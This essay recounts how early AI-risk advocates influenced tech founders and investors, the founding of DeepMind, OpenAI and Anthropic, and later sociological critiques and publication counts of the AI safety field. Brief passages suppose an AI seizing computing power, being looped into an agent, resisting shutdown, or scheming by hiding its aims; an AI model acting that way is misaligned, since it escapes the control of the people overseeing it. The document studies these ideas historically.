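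Researchers in another set of interviews came closer to that argument. The Attack Surface, a newsletter by the interviewer, reports that 20 of the 25 ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, because AI could then improve much faster than people's ability to oversee it. Their concern is close to Good's intelligence explosion, an idea the AAAI panel had been sceptical of in 2009. The 25 worked at leading AI companies or had published on self-improving AI, so they knew the subject well but were also more likely than most researchers to think it important.

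*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Three years earlier, Grace's respondents had disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. A researcher might want a slowdown because of unemployment or misuse, without expecting extinction. But supporting limits on their own field goes well beyond being willing to discuss the risk.

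## Contact with technology founders and company leaders

A technology founder who accepts the case for AI risk can fund an institute or start a company. The advocates reached founders mainly through private introductions and conversations. Outsiders know about these from journalists' interviews, a few published transcripts, and the emails and testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he co-founded in 2015.

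### Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn

According to Karnofsky's notes from his interview with Singularity Institute staff, the institute took in between $500,000 and $700,000 in the year before February 2011. The investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000 of that, between a third and a half of the total.

It is less clear which of the Institute's ideas Thiel was paying for. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article by Hodson, reports that he told the 2009 Singularity Summit he feared a robot uprising less than he feared the singularity taking too long. He thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. He could therefore have supported the Institute because it hoped to build an advanced AI, whatever he thought of its warnings.

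Tallinn's reasons are easier to trace. The Institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for anyone with a good rebuttal to their ideas. He found none and became a donor. This was a weak test of the argument, because people who have never studied a subject seldom have a rebuttal ready. But Tallinn had at least looked for one, and Karnofsky said he might change his mind about the Institute after talking with Tallinn.

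Tallinn and Karnofsky spoke by telephone on 10 May 2011, with Dario Amodei also on the call, and then argued by email until late June. In the published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn said the Institute was the first group to bring the problem to his attention. He admitted that he knew little about its research, and he considered pointing out the problem its most important contribution "by far". He was convinced mainly by the effect of human intelligence on the planet over the past 100,000 years. He could not imagine people building systems as far above humans as humans are above insects without the world changing completely. He put the probability of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits, and gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AGI would arrive within two decades. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease who looks for a cure even if the time for research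 is not ideal.

In Tallinn's experience, developers of narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task, usually did not know about the safety problem, and when they did, their awareness could often be traced to the Institute. This is some of the most direct testimony that the Institute's ideas were reaching industry, but Tallinn was a donor and gave no numbers. He recalled that Moshe Looks, whom he called Google's lead AGI developer, had urged other developers at the Oxford conference that January to listen to Yudkowsky, even if they found it annoying to admit he was right. The Institute's staff told Karnofsky that Google's AGI team had hired a friend of their community and might soon hire another.

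### The objections Tallinn met

Karnofsky first objected that nobody could yet do useful work on the problem. Designing safety tools for AGI in 2011 seemed to him like designing Facebook before the internet existed. He expected people working with narrow AI to overtake the Institute long before an AGI appeared. He thought a narrow AI that could only do philosophy, but did it better than any person, might quickly reproduce everything the Institute had found. Tallinn replied that this was possible, but that one could no more assume it than assume an asteroid would strike that afternoon.

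They spent most of the emails discussing the "tool" that Karnofsky described publicly a year later. He wrote it out as a short program that predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores each outcome against the user's wishes and reports the best action. Only the prediction step would need abilities beyond those of existing computers and people, and Karnofsky saw that step as a calculation with no reason to interfere in the world.

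Tallinn worried that this step, once powerful enough to count as AGI, might have side effects, such as seizing more computing power to improve its answer. He also pointed out that a programmer could easily turn the tool into an agent by adding a loop that repeatedly queries it for the best action and carries that action out. In his example, the loop queries the tool about which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that adding the loop was probably easy but did not expect careful developers to do it. He was more afraid that a greedy person would use the tool to take over the world, a danger that research on Friendly AI would do nothing to prevent.

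Tallinn then argued that if several groups had such systems, competition would put each under enormous pressure to make its own as powerful as possible and to shorten the time it spent waiting for a human decision. Karnofsky agreed that the pressure would exist but thought it mattered little, because the first reckless group to switch on its system would probably win outright. Nobody has built the machines they were discussing in the form they imagined, so later events cannot show who was right. But rivalry between groups of similar strength did become a central problem for the companies described below.

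Tallinn finally tried to restate Karnofsky's position as the probability that the first AGI would be a tool, that it would have no side effects, and that nobody could use it to create a more dangerous system. He put the chance of all three at less than 10 per cent based on the number of conditions alone, and probably less than 1 per cent once he considered the evidence. Karnofsky said this was not exactly his view, since he thought narrow AI would most likely make the Institute's work irrelevant first. He would change his mind if someone persuaded him on the substance, or if he saw "a broad enough consensus of people who ought to know better than I".

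Amodei's doubts were more basic. He found the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that they might not apply to what actually happened, and he suggested that Google or Facebook might soon make discoveries that changed everyone's understanding of intelligent systems. Tallinn expected such discoveries to come from neuroscientists and AGI start-ups instead, with Google as a possible exception. When Tallinn compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb, Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or that the actions people associated with defusing it might be "the ones most likely to set off the bomb", a charge much like the one critics later made against the advocates.

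Tallinn acted as a go-between in the exchange, though neither side persuaded the other. He had programmed computers for most of his life, so he could vouch for the Institute's staff to a funder who felt unable to judge them. He offered to put Karnofsky's arguments to Bostrom, whom he hoped to meet the following week. He was also preparing a talk and was due to speak at the Singularity Summit that October. Over the next three years he helped found and fund CSER and FLI, which gave scholars like Price and Tegmark institutions to work through.

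Tallinn also invested in AI. In a comment under the post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, someone who is evidently Tallinn says he missed DeepMind's first round of funding, but his investment fund joined the second and third and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. At the lower of the reported sale prices, that was worth about $6 million. The investment gave him a connection to people building AGI, but also a financial interest in their success.

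### How DeepMind found its first investor

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. All three had a connection to Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to Thiel, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a *New York Times* investigation that drew on more than 80 interviews.

Hodson gives a different account, in which Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak at the Singularity Summit because Thiel funded it and Hassabis wanted a minute with him. In August 2010 he gave a talk there on using neuroscience to build AGI, and his opening slide showed DeepMind's logo in public for the first time. Hassabis then went to a party at Thiel's house in San Francisco. He told the *Times* that he had prepared for a year to meet Thiel and planned to get his attention by talking about chess. The two accounts are compatible,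 since a speaker at the Institute's conference could easily have asked Yudkowsky for an introduction. But Hodson did not interview Hassabis, and most of Hodson's 25 sources were anonymous.

Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million at the time) of the £2 million that DeepMind raised. The Institute had provided the venue and its best-known writer had made the introduction, but Hassabis already had the ambition. In 1997 he had told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day write a program to beat the best human Go player, and he later took a doctorate in neuroscience to understand the brain before attempting AGI.

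The founders knew the arguments for AI risk and, according to Metz and colleagues, believed that understanding the dangers made them uniquely placed to protect the world. Suleyman said that the goal was to reduce the harm from AI, and that this did not require anyone to stop or pause its development.

Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was trying to build AGI, passed the concern on to Musk about two years later. It was one of the most influential conversions in this history. The two met at a conference run by Thiel's investment fund and afterwards had lunch at SpaceX, where Musk explained that he wanted to colonise Mars so that people could escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow them there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology.

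### The Google sale and the ethics board

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would remain independent, which he considered the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. He changed his mind after Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, and two graduate students auctioned their services late in 2012. Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind all bid, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. Metz and colleagues report that Hassabis then felt he had no choice but to sell. Hodson disagrees, writing that DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for its research by designing games.

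Google and Facebook both wanted to buy DeepMind. Its founders insisted that nobody use the company's technology for military purposes, and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI it produced. Facebook offered the founders more money but would not accept these conditions. Google accepted them and bought DeepMind in January 2014, for $600 million or $650 million depending on the account. The founders apparently gave up money to get these terms, which is better evidence that they were sincere about safety than anything they said about it.

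A contract supported the second condition. Hodson reported in 2019 that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. It gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, no matter when DeepMind created it. One person familiar with the deal told him the agreement had solid legal force. Another said all three founders sat on the board, which would make it less independent of DeepMind than of Google. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about it.

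The public heard of the plan in 2014 through reports such as 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*. A LessWrong *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind describes Suleyman as the founder who pushed Google hardest to agree to the board.

The board first met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX, with Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page both present. Seven weeks earlier, Musk had agreed by email to help start a rival laboratory. Neither Hodson nor Metz and colleagues report any decision by the board, and its members' names were still not public in 2019. Its main power applied only to an AGI, so Google could have honoured the agreement for years without the board having anything to control.

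DeepMind's work in health care is a partial test of how such arrangements work in practice. In 2016 Suleyman set up a separate panel of outsiders to review the company's use of hospital patients' data. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he feared the panel was more for show than real oversight. Julian Huppert, who headed the panel, defended it by pointing out that its members were free to speak openly. In November 2018 Google took over DeepMind's health division, and the partner hospitals got three days' notice. The comparison is imperfect because this panel had no contract like the Ethics Board's, but its members could at least discuss it publicly.

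### Musk's warnings and the founding of OpenAI

Musk began warning the public about AI in 2014. That August he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. In January 2015 he gave FLI $10 million for research grants. Bostrom's book had come out weeks before Musk's first warning, but he had been thinking about the subject since his lunch with Hassabis, so the book probably strengthened a concern he already had.

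Musk also tried to persuade people privately. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he told the court he met President Obama in 2015 and "really just wanted to warn him about AI". He said he had talked about safety to "anyone and everyone", and that his brother called it a buzzkill. In Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’*, he says he focused more on the subject after his meetings with Obama and Google led to no action on the risks.

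Musk's most important failure was his attempt to persuade Page. The two were close friends and had discussed AI for many hours. At Musk's birthday party in July 2015, Page said that people would eventually merge with machines and that many kinds of intelligence would compete, with the best one winning. When Musk answered that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species. Musk told the jury in 2026 that this was why OpenAI exists, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. He also told the jurors that AI "could kill us all", according to Fortune (2026).

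Emails between Sam Altman and Musk show that the plan for OpenAI was under way before the party. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins on 25 May 2015, about two months earlier. Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AI under a nonprofit. On 24 June he set out a fuller plan, in which "safety should be a first-class requirement", and Musk replied, "Agree on all". Musk and Page may still have quarrelled about AI before the party, and the insult may have made Musk more determined.

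AI risk was therefore a real motive for OpenAI, though it was mixed with rivalry. Altman's argument depends on the judgements that nobody could prevent AGI and that it would be safer in other hands than Google's. The advocates' writing did not directly support either one. Yudkowsky, for example, had argued that safety had to be designed into an AI from the start, and a race leaves less time for that. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that evidence submitted before the trial also described a shared wish to build AI more responsibly than Google and Facebook.

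In November 2015 Altman proposed a safeguard in the form of bylaws requiring OpenAI to get its board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk objected to other parts of the structure but not to this one. In December the two exchanged drafts of the opening of OpenAI's announcement. In their drafts, both men promised to benefit humanity and avoid concentrating power, and neither mentioned a danger from AI itself. Musk reminded Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract talent.

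Musk also wanted OpenAI to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He offered to cover whatever others did not give. According to OpenAI's figures in Fortune (2024), Musk gave the nonprofit under $45 million and other donors gave over $90 million. OpenAI published those figures while Musk was suing it, so it had reason to stress how little he gave.

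Three weeks after OpenAI launched on 11 December 2015, someone whose name is redacted in the court records told Musk that the company's approach of publishing AI research openly would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. This person recommended an essay on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with the advocates' supporters. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, understood the argument that if AI improved very suddenly and an unsafe design was easier to build than a safe one, open publication would help an unscrupulous group build it. He answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", but that sharing was useful for recruitment in the meantime. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

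This is unusually clear evidence that a company's leaders had heard an idea from the advocates' circle and took it seriously. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, another founder, gave the public a milder version in an answer he prepared for *Wired*, which said it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. By then Musk's emails were mainly about beating DeepMind, which he said was causing him "extreme mental stress".

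Musk left OpenAI in 2018, after the other founders resisted his plan to take control of it and combine it with his company Tesla. In 2024 he sued, alleging that OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman rejected the idea that he and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity". An OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" when he challenged Musk over AI safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal.

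Both men had strong reasons to tell the court that they had always put safety first. Their 2015 emails to each other are better evidence, but they are incomplete because they come from the two sides of a lawsuit and from OpenAI's own blog posts.

### Private persuasion beside academic outreach

Private persuasion brought results much faster than academic outreach. OpenAI opened less than seven months after Altman's first email, while CSER's first postdoctoral researchers came almost three years after its launch. A founder could spend his own money without the approval of a grants committee or an appointments panel.

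A founder could also decide how much evidence to ask for. Tallinn looked for rebuttals and answered Karnofsky's objections in detail for six weeks. Musk, according to the *Times*, invested soon after hearing a single remark that he could not answer. A founder could skip the questions that philosophers and computer scientists raised in reply to Chalmers about what "intelligence" meant and whether each gain would lead to another. The founders may still have been right, but their support is weaker evidence for the argument than a specialist's would be, because they did not have to satisfy a critic before giving money.

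We also know more about the founders whom the argument persuaded than about those it didn't. Like Page, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook was unconvinced. In an April 2016 email to Musk's staff, a reporter quoted Zuckerberg as calling Musk's fears "hysterical" and saying that AI was much less likely to cause disaster than disease or violence. Many other conversations must have led nowhere and gone unrecorded.

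Contact with company leaders differed most from contact with academics in accountability. Anyone can read McDermott's objection to Chalmers alongside Chalmers's reply and decide who was right. The contract on DeepMind's AGI stayed secret for about five years, and the public learned how OpenAI's founders had reasoned about openness only because the founders fell out. OpenAI's board did have formal power over its chief executive, Altman. In November 2023 its members tried to remove him because they no longer trusted him to build AI that would benefit humanity, but they gave in after five days of pressure from investors and employees.

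### Whether outreach hastened the race

Metz and colleagues find it paradoxical that some of the people keenest to build AI also say they fear it most. Critics charge that the advocates helped bring this about by convincing ambitious people that AGI was possible and enormously important, and by introducing them to investors.

The money lends the charge some support. The table gives only the sums and stakes mentioned in these accounts, not everything each man gave.

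| Person | To groups working on AI risk | To companies building AI |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel | $250,000 to the Singularity Institute in the year before February 2011 | £1.4 million to DeepMind |
| Tallinn | Up to $125,000 in matching gifts to the Singularity Institute, with Edwin Evans | About 1 per cent of DeepMind |
| Musk | $10 million to FLI | An investment in DeepMind, then less than $45 million to OpenAI |

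Thiel put about nine times as much into DeepMind as he had given the Institute in a year. By Hodson's figures, he and the other early investors made a 5,000 per cent return when Google bought the company, which would be a gain of about £70 million for Thiel. Musk's money for OpenAI, a nonprofit, was a donation, and he could reasonably have regarded it as spending on safety, although it paid for an organisation whose purpose was to build AGI.

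The advocates helped DeepMind in 2010, when few investors were interested in AI. Thiel supplied 70 per cent of the company's first £2 million. Six years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players, about a decade earlier than most researchers had expected. Without the Summit and Yudkowsky's introduction, the company might have started later or grown more slowly.

The case for the charge is stronger with OpenAI. Its founders wrote that they wanted to build AGI before Google did, and they competed accordingly. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had joined, and the next day OpenAI raised each founding employee's salary by $100,000. The founders believed that AGI could be catastrophic and that the danger depended on who built it first, which gave them a reason to hurry.

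A similar disagreement led to the founding of Anthropic. Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, an early large language model, but objected to the company's commercial direction after its 2019 deal with Microsoft. He and others tried and failed to persuade the board to remove Altman, and in 2021 a group of about 15 left to start a new company that would build AI under tighter controls. Amodei ran Anthropic, which competed with other companies developing AI, and within about two years it had accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google.

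The main reply is that most of this would have happened anyway. Hinton's auction is good evidence for this. In 2012, Google, Microsoft and Baidu bid tens of millions of dollars for three people who had shown that a neural network could recognise flowers, dogs and cars, and nothing suggests that the advocates had influenced those bids. Page had said early in his career that he built Google solely to found an AI company, and Tallinn believed in 2011 that Google was already working on AGI. Large companies had ample commercial reasons to develop these systems once they worked.

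This reply is convincing about AI in general but less so about the particular companies. Someone would have scaled up neural networks, but it isn't obvious that three separate laboratories would have made AGI their stated goal so early, or that each would have seen the others as a danger to the world. The advocates probably had more effect on who entered the race and how urgently they competed than on whether a race happened. Nobody can say by how many months or years this sped up or slowed down AI development.

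Defenders also point out that these companies now employ people to work on safety. DeepMind's undated statement *We want AI to benefit the world, so we must be thoughtful* describes a safety team that works with colleagues at Google, OpenAI and the Alan Turing Institute, and mentions the company's pledges not to let its technology be used in lethal autonomous weapons. This is the company's own description, and it does not show how much influence the team has. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is firmer evidence, since most of the six researchers who wrote it in 2016 worked at Google Brain or OpenAI, and hardly any company would have paid for such work in 2010.

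But the defence holds only if the safety teams reduce the danger more than the extra competition increases it. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 is a discouraging example. The LessWrong *Book review* reports that AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models until then, and that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Mallaby concluded that companies had little reason to go slowly once the public had taken to ChatGPT. Five months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime".

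## What sociologists, historians and critics found later

By the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, AI safety had attracted enough people and money for social scientists to study it as a community. Several of them published together in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal *First Monday*. Other researchers have since counted and classified tens of thousands of conference papers. Most of this work describes the 2020s, so it is better evidence of what the early campaign became than of what happened in 2011.

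### How the community sustains itself

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Shazeda Ahmed met people interested in AI risk and thought of them as tightly knit but outside the mainstream. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire whose exchange FTX went bankrupt later that year, began giving them large sums through the FTX Future Fund. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she wanted to see what this money would do for a group already well placed to have influence.

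She and four colleagues at Princeton started by looking at the fund's grants to find out who worked on AI safety. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, she said that many of these people had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. They read the same blogs and a small canon of books, including *Superintelligence*.

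Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe people in AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. They examine four of its activities: building a community online through forums and careers advice, forecasting AI progress, doing safety research, and running prize competitions. Their main claim is that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They describe an imaginary student who joins a group that reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Because the forums both recruit people and publish research, each new member adds a reader and a potential author.

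Much of this is true of any academic field. Physicists also teach the students who later review their papers. Ahmed's observations are more worrying because they suggest that outsiders may struggle to correct the community's mistakes. She told Overthink that members posted research on forums without peer review and built on one another's work very quickly because they thought the problem was urgent. She also told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism.

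Ahmed also noticed that some kinds of participation required little agreement. Computer science professors took Future Fund money to free themselves from a semester's teaching, and regarded it as a grant like any other. People wearing effective altruist merchandise told her that they didn't accept all the ideas but liked the community. Counting either group as converts would overestimate how far the argument had spread, as would counting the applicants for FLI's 2015 grants.

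The study has limited use for the early 2010s. Ahmed and colleagues asked how the community maintains itself, not how its first members changed the minds of academics. They also studied it when it was richest. The Singularity Institute had nothing like the Future Fund, and assuming that the community was as organised in 2011 as in 2022 would make the early advocates seem far more effective than they appear in their own records.

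The special issue's editors, Burrell and Metcalf, also had a point of view. Their *Introduction for the special issue* (2024) argues that the power, wealth and ideology of "a small cohort of industrialists" limit what computer scientists can publish. They told Hendrix that several of the papers had struggled to get published, and that earlier reviewers had found some too negative about the community or too sweeping. The contributors then reviewed one another's work. Muehlhauser had complained in 2011 that reviewers disliked unfamiliar ideas. The advocates had also relied on sympathetic editors, and review by allies is weak evidence of quality for either group.

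### The dispute over ancestry

The best-known critique in the special issue, *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024), concerns where the ideas came from. Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, and Émile Torres is a philosopher who spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety. The paper groups together transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose initials form the acronym. Transhumanism aims to use technology to take people beyond their present biological limits, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future.

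Gebru and Torres trace the values behind the pursuit of AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices survive among people trying to build AGI, and that these people use talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which people can test for safety, instead of a machine meant to do everything.

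Torres told Hendrix that without these ideologies, almost nobody would be talking about AGI now. In Torres's view, Google and Microsoft invested for profit, but the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took their goal from the movement. Torres added that Altman had credited Yudkowsky with inspiring him and many others to work on AGI.

The link with transhumanism is well supported. Kurzweil helped launch the Singularity Summit, and FHI worked on human enhancement before it took up AI. But the history looks different depending on which influences a historian traces. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the same culture to both transhumanism and cybernetics, the mid-century study of control and communication in animals and machines. Good's 1965 argument and Michie's 1972 poll also show that the fear of losing control of machines is older than most of the organisations Gebru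 and Torres criticise.

One reply is that an idea's origins don't make it false. Whether a machine would resist being switched off depends on how it works, not on what the first people to theorize about it believed about intelligence or heredity. Gebru and Torres can answer that they are explaining why people want AGI and whose interests its builders neglect. History is relevant to those questions, but it can't settle how likely a catastrophe is.

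Torres also objects to the advocates' vocabulary. In some of their writing, "humanity" includes whatever descendants people may have, so our species could disappear without that counting as human extinction. This is a fair warning to readers of Bostrom and others. But someone can fear that AI will kill everyone alive without wanting a post-human future, and Torres concedes that many employees of the AI companies reject the ideologies or don't know about them. Torres has contacts at DeepMind who criticise the whole outlook while working on specific problems there.

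Critics also complain that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms. When an interviewer asked Tegmark about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Hinton said that digital intelligence replacing people was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Both answers depend on the disputed assumption that extinction is likely enough to compare in importance with harms that are certain.

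*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds that opponents of the risk argument have made their case mostly in the media, and that hardly any scholarly work develops that case systematically. One exception it names is a 2022 paper by Michael Cannon and Vincent Müller, who had edited two of the journal issues that carried the advocates' arguments. This may be because scholars find the risk argument hard to refute, or because those who reject it see no reason to spend time writing about it.

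Fear of losing funding may discourage some critics. Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued in a paper that research on existential risk lacked a rigorous method. In *Luke Kemp and I just published a paper which criticises existential risk*, Cremer recalls that they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it, partly because people disagreed about whether funders would punish them and their institutions. Cremer reports a fear of losing grants, but not an actual loss. Still, people in a field with few funders are likely to hesitate before criticising anyone those funders admire.

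### What the paper counts measure

Researchers have also tried to measure the field by counting its publications, but the results depend heavily on what they count as safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, distinguish a "Catastrophic Conception", which limits the field mainly to disasters from future systems, from a broader one that covers any harm AI may do. The older counts used broad definitions. Two recent counts concentrate on conferences, where machine-learning researchers publish most of their reviewed work. Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap!*, mapped who writes papers with whom, and Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified papers by subject.

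| Study | Material | What counted as safety | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Three databases, 1985–2019 | Nine technical topics, including fairness and privacy, plus ethics and policy | Marked growth from 2015 |
| *AI Safety for Everyone* | 383 papers, from searches in November 2023 | Work motivated by a need for safe AI | Growth from 2016 |
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442 papers on safety or ethics at 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Matches with a list of 114 terms, then a check by a language model | 83.1% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics |
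| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 papers on all subjects at ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | Safety rises from 0.5% to 6.4% of papers |

The broad definitions include much work that the advocates would not have recognised as theirs. In Juric and colleagues' sample, *Expert Systems with Applications* had the most technical papers of any journal, with 249. *Minds and Machines*, which had published Bostrom, had 16. Research on how to explain a system's decisions contributed most to the growth, while reward hacking and "interruptibility", the problem of switching a machine off, received little attention. The largest group of papers in *AI Safety for Everyone* dealt with noisy data and outliers.

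Silva and Oduro's narrower definition is closer to the advocates' subject. They had a language model sort every paper, by title and abstract, into one of four classes: safety, ethics, the reliability and explanation of ordinary systems, or general machine learning. A second model reread the candidates and removed those in which safety or ethics was only a side note, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Silva and Oduro then repeated the process on samples with a model from another developer. One of the two researchers judged 131 disagreements by hand and agreed with the original label in 96. The labels are accurate enough to show a trend, though individual ones will often be wrong.

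They found 34 safety papers in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Safety still made up only 1.5 per cent of all accepted papers in 2023, but in 2025 it overtook ethics, which had stayed between 5 and 7 per cent throughout. Because safety's share rose, the growth of the conferences alone cannot explain the increase in safety papers.

Descriptions from the time fit these low early numbers. Andrew Critch and David Krueger wrote in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) called AI safety "a nascent research community". More than five years after Puerto Rico, the field had regular workshops at the big AI conferences and endorsements from people such as Russell, but it had no conference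 of its own and still produced very few reviewed papers.

Even recently, most of the growth in safety research has not been on the dangers that started the campaign. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 35 per cent of the safety papers Silva and Oduro classified. Attacking models to find their weaknesses and training them to behave well account for another 38 per cent. Only 28 papers, 1.3 per cent, were mainly about scheming and deception, controlling untrustworthy systems, testing for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Silva and Oduro gave each paper only one main topic, so others may touch on these subjects. But a researcher can publish on interpretability because it is interesting or commercially useful, without being concerned about these dangers.

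Silva and Oduro asked whose harm the field counts. Only 11 per cent of the safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics abstracts, and no safety abstract names Black or African-diaspora communities. They admit that this is partly because their definitions class most work on social bias as ethics, so they also checked the wording of all 254 papers about race. Only three described racial harm in the language of safety. They argue that this is because the field's idea of humanity leaves Black people out. A milder explanation would be that most safety abstracts describe models and hardly mention people at all. That explains only part of the gap, since 246 safety papers do mention harm to people and only eight mention race.

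Roytburg and Miller studied the same division between safety and ethics researchers by tracing co-authorship among 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They could link 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs within five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5 per cent when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random.

Their claim that a few people hold the two fields together is weaker than it sounds. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest links between the fields, but the figure was still 53 per cent when labels were assigned at random. Most of that concentration arises because a few people co-author with many others. The data also begin in 2020, so they cannot show whether the early advocates' separate vocabulary and institutions caused the split.

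### Standing in universities now

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, as saying that until quite recently most academics dismissed AI safety as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". She now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" and says universities have no shortage of students for it. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years.

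Students can want to join a field before universities commit to it. Russell founded a centre for safe AI at Berkeley in 2016, but Oxford allowed its older Future of Humanity Institute to close on 16 April 2024, after 19 years. Asterisk quotes the institute's closing statement, which described "increasing administrative headwinds" from the Faculty of Philosophy. Safety papers at the main conferences more than tripled that year, and the subject no longer depended on the university base that had once given it prestige.

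AI safety specialists do not all agree with the advocates either. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 of them about how AI might go wrong and what to do about it. Many gave the traditional answer, that a system with the wrong goals might take over, but opposition to such views was more common than the interviewer had expected.

Many safety researchers still avoid academic publication, as the Singularity Institute did in 2011. Krueger had heard three reasons from those outside universities: the people they want to reach already work with them, they don't know how to write machine-learning papers, and they are too busy. Others think there isn't enough time left to go through publication. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is "like three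 years in the rest of the world".

The slowness of peer review is a better excuse for skipping it now than it was in 2011. The Singularity Institute worked on theory that could have waited a year, but a test of a new model may be useless once the next model is out. Mainstream machine-learning researchers also post their papers online before review, and some overworked reviewers now have ChatGPT write their reviews. A researcher who skips a conference today therefore loses less prestige, and perhaps less useful criticism, than Muehlhauser would have.

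But the loss of scrutiny has drawbacks. Juric and colleagues warned in 2020 that unreviewed blog posts made people more likely to reinvent existing ideas. Language researchers have complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers to interpretability are now doing this. Another group compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI hides its real aims, to the ape-language research of fifty years ago, when scientists who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into what the apes did. The scheming studies come mostly from a small set of overlapping authors who already expect AGI soon, and interpreting a machine's motives is the kind of work that most needs readers with different expectations.

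As in 2011, researchers can avoid most of the delay by posting a paper before submitting it. Faster journals would not solve a separate problem with work inside companies. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that staff faced "a much, much lower bar" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its dangers, and outside reviewers cannot correct a paper that a company never releases.

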